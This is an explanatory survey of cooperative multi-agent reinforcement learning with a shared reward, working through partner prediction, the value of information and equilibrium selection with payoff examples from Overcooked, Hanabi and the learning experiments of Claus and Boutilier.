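# Mutual prediction and cooperation between two learning agents with a shared reward

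## What does it mean to share a reward without seeing the partner's choice?

Cooperative multi-agent learning is the study of how several learning programs come to work as a team when they share one score. A common example is a kitchen where two cooks have to make onion soup. Either of them could fetch the next onion, and they move at the same moment without speaking. They might both go for the onion, so that nobody fetches a plate, or each might leave it to the other, so that the pot stays empty. The kitchen comes from the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, turned into a test for learning agents.

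Each cook is an agent, meaning anything that observes its surroundings and picks actions. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to get more reward, a number that the environment returns after each step. The two cooks have a common reward, which means that both receive the same reward signal and try to maximise it. A served soup gives the same reward to the cook who filled the pot and the cook who carried the plate. Their joint action is the pair of actions they take at the same step, such as (onion, plate).

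Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, sets out the standard formal version. At each step the world is in some state s. Agent 1 picks an action a₁ from its set A₁ while agent 2 picks a₂ from A₂, and the team gets one reward R(s, a₁, a₂). Each agent may see only part of the state, so it chooses on the basis of its own history h of past observations and actions. The probability of a joint action is then a product:

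π(a₁, a₂ | h₁, h₂) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂)

Given their histories, the two agents choose independently, because neither sees the other's choice. For example, two cooks might need to split up so that one gets an onion and the other gets a plate. A head chef could toss one coin to decide who gets which, and the cooks would never do the same job. If each cook tosses their own coin instead, they pick the same job half the time.

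In this condition, neither agent sees what the other is currently choosing, though it may have seen earlier choices. The current choice can still be predictable. *SpatialToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other agents in physical space, includes a task in which two agents must pick complementary objects at the same time without communicating. One agent has watched the other explore and knows that it always takes the nearest object it has seen, so it can work out the other's choice without seeing it.

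### What an agent knows of its partner's past

Experiments differ a good deal in how much of the partner's earlier behaviour an agent gets to see.

*Decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning with shared actions* (2020) formalizes the case where agents can see past choices. Each agent sees its own private state and all agents' earlier actions, but never the others' private states. A cook can then count how often the partner has gone for onions, though the count may still mislead if the partner was acting on something only the partner could see.

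An agent often sees its partner's past choices only through their effects. Boutilier (2013), in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates*, expected fully observable actions to be rare in practice, because actions can fail and an onlooker sees only the result. In his example, two agents each try to move left or right, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. If an agent thought both moves equally likely and then finds its partner on the left, it should be 90% confident that the partner meant to go there. A failure to meet is weak evidence of a bad choice, since two agents that both try to go left end up in the same place only 82% of the time.

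In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026), language models control a simulated human and a robot that tidy a house together. In the baseline condition, each agent sees objects, their locations and whether an agent is holding them, but isn't told what its partner is doing. It must infer this mainly from changes such as a moved cup, and if it is in another room, it doesn't see the change until it comes back.

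In the most restrictive condition, the agent never sees the partner's choices. *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) studies agents that observe a global state but no actions except their own. This condition overlaps with the previous one, because the partner's actions help shape that state, and even the reward alone gives some information about them. In practice, the difference is in what the learning rule uses. An independent learner estimates the value of its own actions and ignores the partner's. A joint-action learner estimates the value of joint actions and keeps beliefs about what the partner will choose, so it needs to observe the partner's actions. *Deep Decentralized Multi-task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2017) calls such observation a strong assumption when agents see only part of their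 environment, and favours independent learners as more practical, although their learning problem is harder.

### When either agent could do the job

Two agents have overlapping action spaces when they share some or all of their available actions, so that either agent could do the same job. Two agents can also have no actions in common.

- **Identical** (A₁ = A₂). Both Overcooked players have the same six actions. In the variant that *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) uses, with tomatoes in place of onions, both players can contribute to every stage from collecting the ingredients to delivering the soup.
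- **Partly shared.** In the household of Szlatincsán and colleagues the robot has nine types of action, such as navigating, picking up and placing. The simulated human has those nine and five more: cleaning, filling, pouring, and switching things on and off. The human could do anything the robot does, but the robot can't wash a cup.
- **Disjoint** (no action in common). *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats this as the worst case for one way of controlling different agents with a single network, which is to give the network an output for every action that any of them has. With disjoint sets that takes as many outputs as all the agents' lists put together. A more practical network has only as many outputs as the longest single list, and each agent reads off the ones it needs.

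Two agents can have the same actions without being able to do the same jobs. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023) uses an Overcooked kitchen called Forced Coordination, which places the players in separate sections. Both players have the same six actions, but neither can serve a dish alone. For most purposes this is close to the disjoint case, because prediction depends on whether the agents could do the same jobs.

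When agents' jobs overlap, the agents may collide or duplicate work. In the version of Overcooked used in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), two players who step towards the same square at once both stay where they are. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) gives an example of duplicated work, in which both players fetch a dish when only one soup is cooking. In one run that *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes, all three language-model agents on a team independently claimed the same task in the first round. Agents whose jobs don't overlap can't fail in these ways, though they can still keep each other waiting.

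But overlap also lets each agent use its own habits to predict its partner, by working out what it would do in the partner's place. Cognitive scientists call this simulation theory, which *Artificial Empathy* (2026) traces to Robert Gordon's 1986 claim that people often put themselves in another person's place to explain what that person does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues mathematically that an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its surroundings can use that self-model to predict others more accurately.

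Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built agents that infer the other player's goal by running their own policy from that player's position. In their door game, one agent has to stand on a switch that opens a door while the other walks through to its goal. There are five doors, and only the walker knows which one it needs. The agent at the switches can use its own policy to interpret the walker's movements only if it has also learned to be a walker. Being able to do the walker's job is not enough by itself, so the method works when each agent has learned both roles. Raileanu and colleagues left partners with different action spaces to future work.

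Relying on habits can also lead to mistakes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a human player who stands near a finished soup while an AI player faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the layout, the best plan is for the human to add the onion and the AI to deliver the soup, but the human seems to be heading for a plate. An AI that expects its partner to play optimally will assume the human is about to turn round, and will go for a plate as well.

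### One reward, several good answers

When two agents share a reward, neither can gain at the other's expense. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call such situations games of pure common interest, in which anything that raises one agent's payoff also raises the other's, as distinct from games of mixed motives and of pure conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, so even a perfect prediction doesn't remove the incentive to betray. But a cook who shares a reward with a partner and knows where the partner is going has no reason to do anything but coordinate.

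The agents still face a coordination problem. (Onion, plate) and (plate, onion) may be equally good, while (onion, onion) wastes a trip. Boutilier observes that agents in a fully cooperative game can easily list the best joint actions but have no way to tell which one to aim for. If they aim for different ones, the resulting joint action may not be among the best.

A central planner doesn't face this problem. When both agents see the whole state, Amato explains, a planner can treat the pair as one agent whose actions are the joint actions, solve that ordinary problem, and give each agent its half of the solution, which also settles which of several equally good solutions they use. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that the same reduction is "silently false" for agents that learn independently, because it gives the correct value of the best joint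 action but doesn't determine which of several best joint actions each agent will aim for. Partial views make the problem harder even for a planner. A computer can find the best policy for one fully informed agent in polynomial time, but finding the best pair of policies for agents with separate partial views can take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

A convention is one of several workable ways of coordinating that a pair has settled on, such as driving on the right. An agent without a convention to rely on needs a partner model, which is whatever it uses, explicitly or implicitly, to predict its partner's behaviour. The model may be as simple as a tally of past choices. Mistakes in the model do harm because a partner's unexpected blunder hurts both agents. Carroll and colleagues contrast this with a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss and an opponent's unexpected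 blunder can only help.

When a partner is also learning, its behavior changes over time, which makes the agent's environment non-stationary. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this happens even when nothing in the kitchen itself has changed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) sorts the ways of coping with non-stationarity into five categories: ignore the change, forget old experience, respond to a particular type of opponent, learn a model of the other agents, or use theory of mind.

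Many systems reduce the problem through centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning procedure can use any information, including the other agents' policies, but afterwards each agent must act on its own history alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the dominant approach in cooperative multi-agent learning. One common form uses a critic, a network that scores joint actions during training and is not used after deployment.

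Theory of mind is the attribution of goals, beliefs or other mental states to another agent in order to explain or predict its behaviour. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a driver who can't see a pedestrian but infers that one is there because the cars ahead have stopped. Theory of mind involves more than counting an agent's past choices, and it has different levels, from beliefs about the kitchen to beliefs about the partner's beliefs.

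### Overcooked and Hanabi

In the Overcooked environment of Carroll and colleagues, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, tip it into a dish and serve it. Each serving gives every player a reward of 20. A player can move in four directions, stay still or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves depending on what it is facing. Games in their experiments last 400 steps, so a score of 200 means ten soups. The players can see each other move around, which makes past choices visible and leaves only the current one hidden. There are five kitchens:

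- *Cramped Room* is a small shared space where the players easily bump into each other.
- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each player a better position for some jobs than for others.
- *Coordination Ring* has the players travel around a loop, where they block each other unless they agree on a direction.
- *Forced Coordination* separates them, as described above. Collisions disappear, but the players need a joint plan.
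- *Counter Circuit* rewards passing onions across a counter over the more obvious tactic of carrying them round it.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build each colour in ascending order. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, plays a card or discards one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand and uses one of eight tokens. The team can regain tokens by discarding or by completing a colour. Under the published rules, three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Otherwise, the team scores one point for each card it has placed, up to 25.

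Unlike the two cooks, Hanabi players take turns and see every action, so no current choice is hidden. But they can't see their own cards, and Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players everything about their cards if the hints are taken literally. Good players therefore ask why a partner chose one hint over another, and choose their own hints by predicting how the partner will interpret them. This has made Hanabi a standard test of theory of mind in machines, and *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) uses it to evaluate language models.

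The conventions that emerge can be ones that no human would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that its newest card was playable. An agent's score can therefore depend on its partner. Researchers test agents in self-play with the partners they trained with, and in cross-play with partners from separate training runs, which may have settled on a different code.

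## When is a prediction of the partner's choice worth having?

A cook who expects a partner to go for the onion would normally go for a plate. If the cook is only fairly sure, the right choice also depends on how much each possible mistake would cost. A best response takes both into account: it is the action with the highest expected reward given a prediction of the partner. For each of its own actions, agent 1 takes the joint reward that would follow from each partner action, multiplies it by the predicted probability of that partner action, and adds up the products:

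expected reward of a₁ = Σ P(a₂) × R(a₁, a₂), summed over all partner actions a₂

Agent 1 then picks the a₁ with the highest total. A decision-maker would use the same rule for any uncertain fact, such as whether it will rain.

Now suppose that the agent gets a forecast k before it acts, perhaps because the partner glances at the onions. The value of the forecast is the gain over the best action chosen without it:

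value = Σ P(k) × (best expected reward given k) − (best expected reward without k)

*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013) proves that perfect information never lowers expected reward, because picking the best action for each case is at least as good as picking one action for all cases. The paper also proves that if one fact affects the reward only through a second fact, knowing the second is worth at least as much as knowing the first. So if a glance matters only as a hint about the partner's choice, seeing it can't be worth more than knowing the choice.

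These results assume that the partner doesn't react to being predicted. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that in a game, all the players may react when one of them learns more, and a player can end up worse off as a result. Two agents with a common reward could always agree to ignore new information, so their best possible score doesn't fall. But an agent that starts acting on forecasts can still lower the score they actually get if its partner was relying on its old behaviour.

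### A job that either agent could do

Suppose agent 1 can do job L or job M, and agent 2 can do M or R. L and R are worth 4 each. M is worth 10, but it pays only once, so a second agent on M adds nothing. The joint rewards are:

| | Agent 2 does M | Agent 2 does R |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 does L** | 14 | 8 |
| **Agent 1 does M** | 10 | 14 |

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards* (Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a practical case with the same feature, in which drones monitor road traffic. When two drones watch the same road at the same time, the second adds no new information.

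Let q be the probability that agent 2 does M. If agent 1 does M, the expected reward is 10q + 14(1 − q), or 14 − 4q. If it does L, the expected reward is 14q + 8(1 − q), or 8 + 6q. The two are equal at q = 0.6, and M is better when q is lower. Agent 1 should do M even if agent 2 is slightly more likely than not to do it too, because duplicating M gives the team 4 less reward than the best reply, while leaving M undone gives it 6 less.

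More generally, if L is worth l and M is worth m, M is the better choice when q is below 1 − l/m. This threshold doesn't depend on the value of R, because agent 1 can't affect whether R gets done.

If agent 1 knew its partner's choice, it could always earn 14. How much that knowledge adds depends on the partner's habits:

| Probability that agent 2 does M | Always doing M | Always doing L | Value of a perfect prediction |
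|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 0.6 |

A prediction is worth most at 0.6, where agent 1 has no reason to prefer either job. It is worth little when the partner has firm habits, because an agent that knows those habits already does nearly as well as it could. Once the pair has settled on a convention, a further prediction is worth nothing. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) likewise measures a signal's value by what it adds to the information a decision-maker already has.

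Real forecasts are imperfect, so suppose a cue predicts agent 2's choice with accuracy c, whether that choice is M or R, and agent 2 does M half the time. Agent 1 does L when the cue predicts M, and M when it predicts R. The reward is 14 if the prediction is correct. If it is wrong, the reward is 8 when neither agent does M and 10 when both do. These two errors are equally likely, so the average reward after a wrong prediction is 9. The expected reward is therefore 14c + 9(1 − c), or 9 + 5c.

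Without the cue, agent 1 can earn 12 by always doing M, so the cue is useful only if it is more than 60% accurate. If the cue is 90% accurate, agent 1 earns 13.5 by following it. A cue that is 55% accurate is better than chance, but agent 1 would earn 11.75 by following it, less than by ignoring it.

### Only a change of action pays

A prediction has value only if it sometimes changes what the agent does. In the example, agent 1 chooses M by default. When the cue points to R, agent 1 still chooses M, so the cue gains it nothing. The cue can help only when it points to M and agent 1 switches to L. The partner then chooses M with probability c, so L gives an expected reward of 8 + 6c and M gives 14 − 4c, a difference of 10c − 6. Since the cue points to M half the time, its average value is 5c − 3 when c is above 0.6.

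The required accuracy also depends on how common M is. If the partner does M only a quarter of the time, more of the forecasts of M are false alarms, so the cue has to be about 82% accurate before agent 1 should act on it.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) has a simpler example in which any cue that beats chance is useful. The decision-maker earns 1 for matching the true one of two equally likely possibilities and 0 otherwise, so a cue with accuracy c is worth c − ½. Even weak evidence can decide its choice because it is initially indifferent between its two actions, whereas agent 1 starts with a reason to prefer M.

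The same work also shows that information can change an agent's beliefs without being useful. Suppose the decision-maker in the matching problem has one cue that is 75% accurate and gets a second, independent cue that is just as accurate. If the cues agree, the decision-maker's confidence rises to 90%, but its choice stays the same. If they disagree, they cancel out and it may as well follow the first, so the second cue adds no value. In the L, M and R example, a second cue does help a little, raising the value from 0.75 to about 0.94, because agent 1 goes back to M when the cues disagree.

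Getting a prediction can also involve a loss, such as a delay, which Poh and Horvitz subtract from the value of the information. In the example, a 70% cue is worth 0.5, so agent 1 should just do M if stopping to watch its partner for the cue lowers the reward by more than 0.5. But one forecast may inform several decisions. A cook who knows where the partner is going can choose both a job and a path that avoids a collision. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that adding a second decision never makes information less valuable if the payoffs of the two decisions are added together.

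### Overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient

Predicting a partner's choice can be valuable even when the two agents have no actions in common. Suppose a vault has two locks that two agents must turn together. Agent 1 can turn key A or sweep room A, while agent 2 can turn key B or sweep room B. Opening the vault is worth 10, each swept room is worth 3, and turning one key alone achieves nothing. If agent 2 turns its key, agent 1 should turn its own, for a reward of 10 instead of 3. If agent 2 sweeps, agent 1 should sweep too, for 6 instead of 3. Against a partner that turns its key half the time, agent 1's best fixed choice is to turn its key, which earns 6.5 on average, compared with 8 if it could predict its partner perfectly.

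Overlap alone doesn't make a prediction useful either. If L in the first example were worth 12 instead of 4, both agents could still do M and duplicate each other's work. But if agent 1 did L, the reward would be 22 when its partner does M and 16 when it does R, compared with 10 and 14 if agent 1 did M. Agent 1 should therefore do L whatever its partner does. Even a perfect prediction would be worthless, because the partner's choice greatly affects the reward but doesn't change which action is best.

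Agents can also interfere with each other without taking the same action. The drones of Zolfimoselo and colleagues can be at different junctions and still watch some of the same roads. In one arrangement, four drones together cover every road visible from a fifth junction, so a fifth drone there would add nothing. Predicting the partner's choice is useful if that choice changes which of an agent's own actions is best, and comparing lists of actions isn't enough to determine that.

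### What does it cost to hide the current choice?

If agent 2 picks M or R at random, agent 1 earns 2 less on average when it can't see the current choice (12 instead of 14). If agent 2 always does M and agent 1 knows it, agent 1 earns the same whether or not it sees the choice. How much agent 1 loses by not seeing the choice therefore depends partly on whether the agents have good, stable policies that each can count on.

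Hiding the partner's choice also limits which joint behaviours are possible. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, 2000) compares a joint controller, which chooses a pair of actions, with a factored controller, which chooses each action separately. In its example, one part of the controller chooses the drink for a meal and the other chooses the food, and the best diet is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. A joint controller can follow this diet exactly. If separate controllers keep the same proportions but choose independently, they serve a mismatched meal, such as vodka with cereal, 18% of the time.

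This limitation doesn't lower the best achievable score for two agents that maximise a common reward and see the full state. A random mixture of joint actions earns the average of their rewards, which can't be higher than the best of them. The agents can therefore do at least as well by always taking the best joint action, which needs no coordinated randomness. In the first example, agent 1 can always do L while agent 2 always does M.

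The same holds over many steps. Peshkin and colleagues point out that when a team sees the full state, the best plan a central planner could give it needs no randomness, only one fixed action for each agent in each state. Zolfimoselo and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that depend on the whole course of events, if every agent sees the joint state and the shared history. Even the odd diet is then possible without a joint controller, because the two parts can follow a calendar and serve vodka with pickles every tenth day.

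Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about separate policies in *Action-Graph Policies*. In their example, exactly two of five drones have to climb to a high altitude. If each drone climbs with the same probability, the team succeeds at most 34.56% of the time, when that probability is 0.4. But the drones can use different probabilities, and if two particular drones always climb and the other three never do, the team always succeeds.

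Gupta and colleagues also prove that separate policies can fall short of the optimum, but their proof relies on a state that no agent can see. Each of the two possible states requires a different joint action, so separate policies succeed at most half the time. A central controller that couldn't see the state would do no better, so the loss in this case comes from missing information about the world.

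The drone example does show what goes wrong when agents are interchangeable. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies the smallest case, the XOR game, in which two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If both follow an identical policy that picks the first action with probability α, they earn 2α(1 − α) on average, which is at most 0.5. With separate policies, they can earn 1 every time. Fu and colleagues prove that ordinary trial-and-error improvement of the two policies can find such a solution, though which of the two solutions it finds may depend on the starting policies.

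Some methods avoid the problem by giving agents more information before they act. In Gupta and colleagues' method, agents first compute a shared summary of how everyone's available actions fit together. They succeed 80–95% of the time on coordination tasks with limited views and penalties for mismatches, compared with 10–25% for other methods. In other systems, agents choose in turn, and later agents see the earlier choices. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours this approach and argues that independent policies often miss the best result because they can't cover all the possible strategies. But a team that sees the full state needs only one of the best strategies to get a high reward. Fu and colleagues want to cover all the strategies for other reasons, such as exploring varied behaviour and adapting to people.

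Hiding the partner's current choice does more harm when the partner knows something the agent doesn't. In the door game of Raileanu and colleagues, only the walker knows which of five doors it needs. If both agents had to choose a door at once, with no earlier movements to observe and all the doors equally likely, the agent at the switches would be right one time in five. No prior agreement could improve on that, but seeing the walker's current choice would solve the problem.

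When the agents see everything, they still have to find a good pair of policies. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes a full search impractical. Zolfimoselo and colleagues plan for one agent at a time, taking the earlier agents' policies as given. For rewards that add up over time, this gets at least half the best possible score, apart from estimation error. It does better than that in the L, M and R example, where agent 1, planned first, takes M for 10 and agent 2 then adds 4 by taking R. The order of planning settles who does what, but agents that choose on their own have no such order.

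### Choosing between equally good solutions

The L, M and R example has two best joint actions, (L, M) and (M, R), both worth 14. The same 60% threshold applies to agent 2's choice between M and R. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to do either job, M seems better to both, so both do M and get a reward of 10. Each agent chose the best response to its prediction, but both predictions were wrong because the partner made the same calculation.

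In the kitchen, the payoffs may give no guidance at all. If (onion, plate) and (plate, onion) are equally good, a cook who thinks the partner is as likely to fetch one as the other has no reason to choose either. A better prediction would help, but the partner's choice depends on what the partner expects the cook to do. Krafft, Baker and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination*, call this a circular dependence: a rational agent intends to coordinate only if it believes that the others intend to as well. In their game, a player can take a safe option or a risky one that pays off only if the partner takes it too. When conditions are known to be right for the risky option, it is worth taking if the probability that the partner will join in is at least

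(safe reward − reward for a mismatch) ÷ (reward for a match − reward for a mismatch)

Peshkin and colleagues describe a game with a common reward where this threshold is high. The first agent can choose a safe path worth 5, or a risky one where both agents then choose action a or b. They earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they don't. The threshold is (5 + 10) ÷ (10 + 10), or 75%. If the first agent thinks its partner will choose a between 25% and 75% of the time, it can't do better than the safe path. Its partner then has no reason to commit to a or b, since the choice never comes up. The pair is in a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and it earns 5 when it could earn 10.

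In experiments by Peshkin and colleagues, learning agents typically moved towards this poor solution at first but ended up close to the full 10. Their policies always gave the risky path some probability, so the second agent always had something to gain by committing to one action.

People often solve such problems with a focal point, a solution that stands out for reasons unrelated to its payoff. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Other places would have worked just as well, but the station was the natural guess because it was known as a meeting place.

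*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 win, so players who chose at random would match 1% of the time. People often settle on 1, 50 or 100. All 100 matching pairs are equilibria, but game theory doesn't predict which one the players will choose.

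A focal point provides an initial prediction for the best-response rule, even if people favor it only slightly. Suppose 60% of people would call heads when asked to name a side of a coin. Two people who each follow their own inclination match 52% of the time. If both know that heads is more popular and choose the best response to that, they both call heads and always match.

Dividing up jobs is harder, because the two agents have to do different things. If both cooks go for the job that stands out most, they end up doing the same one. They need a cue that tells them apart, such as who is nearer to the onions. Aharon and colleagues study a similar problem with the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players each decide who should get each disk on a board and are penalized if they disagree. One simple strategy is to give each disk to the closest player. The game is only partly cooperative,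 since both players want disks for themselves, but the same rule would work for two cooks with a common reward.

A focal point works only if the same thing stands out to both agents. Aharon and colleagues note that a single focal point is guaranteed only if the players judge prominence and break ties in the same way. They tested whether language models meet this condition, using multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the instructions, participants simply picked an answer, guessed a partner's answer, or tried to coordinate with a partner. The researchers measured how often two randomly chosen participants would give the same answer.

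The main comparison covered seven open-weight models. When told only to pick, the models agreed with one another more often than people did. This advantage shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate. The models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones, where the models tended to choose central options while people drew on a wider range of cues.

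More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate, and sometimes made them worse at it. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first option in the list. Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the list, so that rule didn't help predict the choice of a partner who saw the list in a different order. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, and raised their agreement to the human level or above. Models from the same family also agreed more often, as one would expect if each can use its own first choice to predict its partner's.

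## Do learners that track their partner find better joint actions?

So far the agents have known the reward for every joint action. A learning agent usually doesn't know these rewards at first and has to estimate them by trial and error while its partner does the same. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) asked whether such an agent does better if it keeps track of its partner. In their experiments, two agents play the same small game many times. Both receive the same reward, and neither sees the other's current choice before making its own.

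They compared the two kinds of learner. An independent learner keeps one number Q(a) for each of its own actions, which estimates the reward that the action brings. After choosing a and receiving the reward r, it updates the estimate:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ × (r − Q(a))

The learning rate λ sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. If λ is 0.1, an estimate of 5 rises to 5.5 after a reward of 10.

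A joint-action learner applies the same update to joint actions, so it has a separate estimate Q(a₁, a₂) for each pair. It also counts how often its partner has chosen each action, and treats those frequencies as the probabilities P(a₂) of the partner's next choice. It then values its own action a₁ at

EV(a₁) = Σ P(a₂) × Q(a₁, a₂), summed over all partner actions a₂

This is the best-response formula with learned estimates in place of known rewards.

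Both learners have to try actions that don't currently look best, or they will never discover better ones. They choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/T), where T is a temperature that falls over time. If two actions are valued at 6 and 4, a learner picks the higher-valued one 55% of the time at a temperature of 10, and 88% of the time at a temperature of 1.

### A game where tracking made little difference

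In the first game, each agent has two actions, and the pair earns 10 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. Claus and Boutilier averaged the results over 100 trials. Independent learners coordinated quickly and settled on each of the two solutions in about half the trials. Joint-action learners were only somewhat more likely to be coordinating after the same number of rounds.

This is because both kinds of learner end up with nearly the same values. Suppose the partner picks the first action 60% of the time. A joint-action learner values its own first action at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. An independent learner never observes its partner's actions, but if it has tried its first action many times, it has earned 10 on about 60% of those tries and 0 on the rest, so its estimate also averages out to about 6. Claus and Boutilier attributed the joint-action learners' small lead to larger gaps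 between their values, which made them favour the better action slightly more strongly.

A joint-action learner also learns which pairs of actions give a reward of 10, but when it chooses an action, it uses that information only to compute an average.

### How the best joint action comes to look bad

The average can also point the wrong way. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game has three actions per agent and a penalty for certain mismatches, which is −10 in this version:

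| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| **Agent 1: b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | −10 | 0 | 10 |

Early in learning, the partner is exploring and picks each action about a third of the time. Action a then earns (10 + 0 − 10) ÷ 3 = 0 on average, and so does c, while b earns 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. With a penalty of −100, a and c would average −30. Actions a and c look better than b only if the penalty is milder than −8. Once both agents favour b, neither can gain by switching alone, so they keep earning 2 when they could earn 10.

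Claus and Boutilier tried penalties from 0 to −100 and found that larger ones made the agents less likely to reach either of the best joint actions. They plotted the results for joint-action learners and reported the same general pattern for independent learners.

The climbing game has a single best joint action, (a, a), with heavy losses next to it:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
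| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, work out what agent 1 earns on average if agent 2 picks at random:

- a: (11 − 30 + 0) ÷ 3 = −6.33
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6) ÷ 3 = −5.67
- c: (0 + 0 + 5) ÷ 3 = 1.67

Agents rank the action needed for the best result last, which researchers call relative overgeneralisation. They prefer an action that does tolerably well whatever the partner does over one that does very well with the right reply.

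Predicting the partner accurately doesn't help. Suppose agent 1 is a joint-action learner that has learned all nine rewards exactly and knows that agent 2 picks each action a third of the time. Its formula gives the same three averages, and c is the best response to a partner that picks at random. But agent 2 is picking at random only because it is still learning, and by answering with c, agent 1 takes away agent 2's reason to settle on a. If agent 2 divides its other choices equally between b and c, agent 1 should choose a only when it expects agent 2 to choose a more than 61% of the time.

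In Claus and Boutilier's runs, the pair almost always started at (c, c), which is worth 5. Agent 1 then learned that b earns 6 while its partner plays c, and switched to b. Agent 2 could then earn 7 by switching to b too, and the pair stayed at (b, b). From then on, a looks even worse than before to an agent that predicts its partner accurately, because switching to a alone would change the reward from 7 to -30.

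Tracking the partner can even slow these small steps. Agent 2 gains by moving from c to b only if it thinks the probability that agent 1 will choose b is above 5/6. If it has seen agent 1 choose c 100 times, it has to see b more than 500 times before its estimate exceeds 5/6. Claus and Boutilier regard the weight given to old experience as the main drawback of joint-action learners. In early trials, they had better results with agents that counted only recent choices.

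They also argue that both kinds of learner will eventually settle on an equilibrium if exploration decreases in the right way. It may not be the best equilibrium, and in complicated games reaching it may take too long to be practical.

### Ignoring bad rewards

A joint-action learner in the penalty game has the information to do better, since its joint estimates show that (a, a) and (c, c) both give a reward of 10. Claus and Boutilier tried three ways of using it. The first values each action by the best reward it could bring. This did badly because a and c then look equally good to both agents, who have no basis for choosing the same one. The second multiplies that best reward by the probability that the partner will choose the matching action. The third blends the best reward with the ordinary expected value. The second and third reached (a, a) or (c, c) every time, and the third lost less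 reward while learning.

Prediction helped here only when combined with optimism. The optimistic values identified the two joint actions worth aiming for, and the record of the partner's choices helped the agents aim for the same one. Claus and Boutilier call these experiments preliminary.

Later researchers applied optimism to independent learners, which can't see the partner's choices at all. With a common reward, a bad result may only mean that the partner was exploring, so it can make sense to disregard it. Three versions of the idea differ in how much they disregard:

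- **Optimistic learning** raises an estimate after a better reward and never lowers it. In the climbing game, agent 1 ends up valuing a at 11, b at 7 and c at 5, which is the right order. Lauer and Riedmiller introduced this method in 2000. To choose between equally good solutions, their agents keep the first good action they find until another one looks better.
- **Hysteretic learning** uses a high learning rate for rewards above the current estimate and a low one for rewards below it. If the first rate is ten times the second and the partner picks at random, agent 1's estimates settle at around 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c. That is again the right order, although the agent hasn't ignored the losses entirely.
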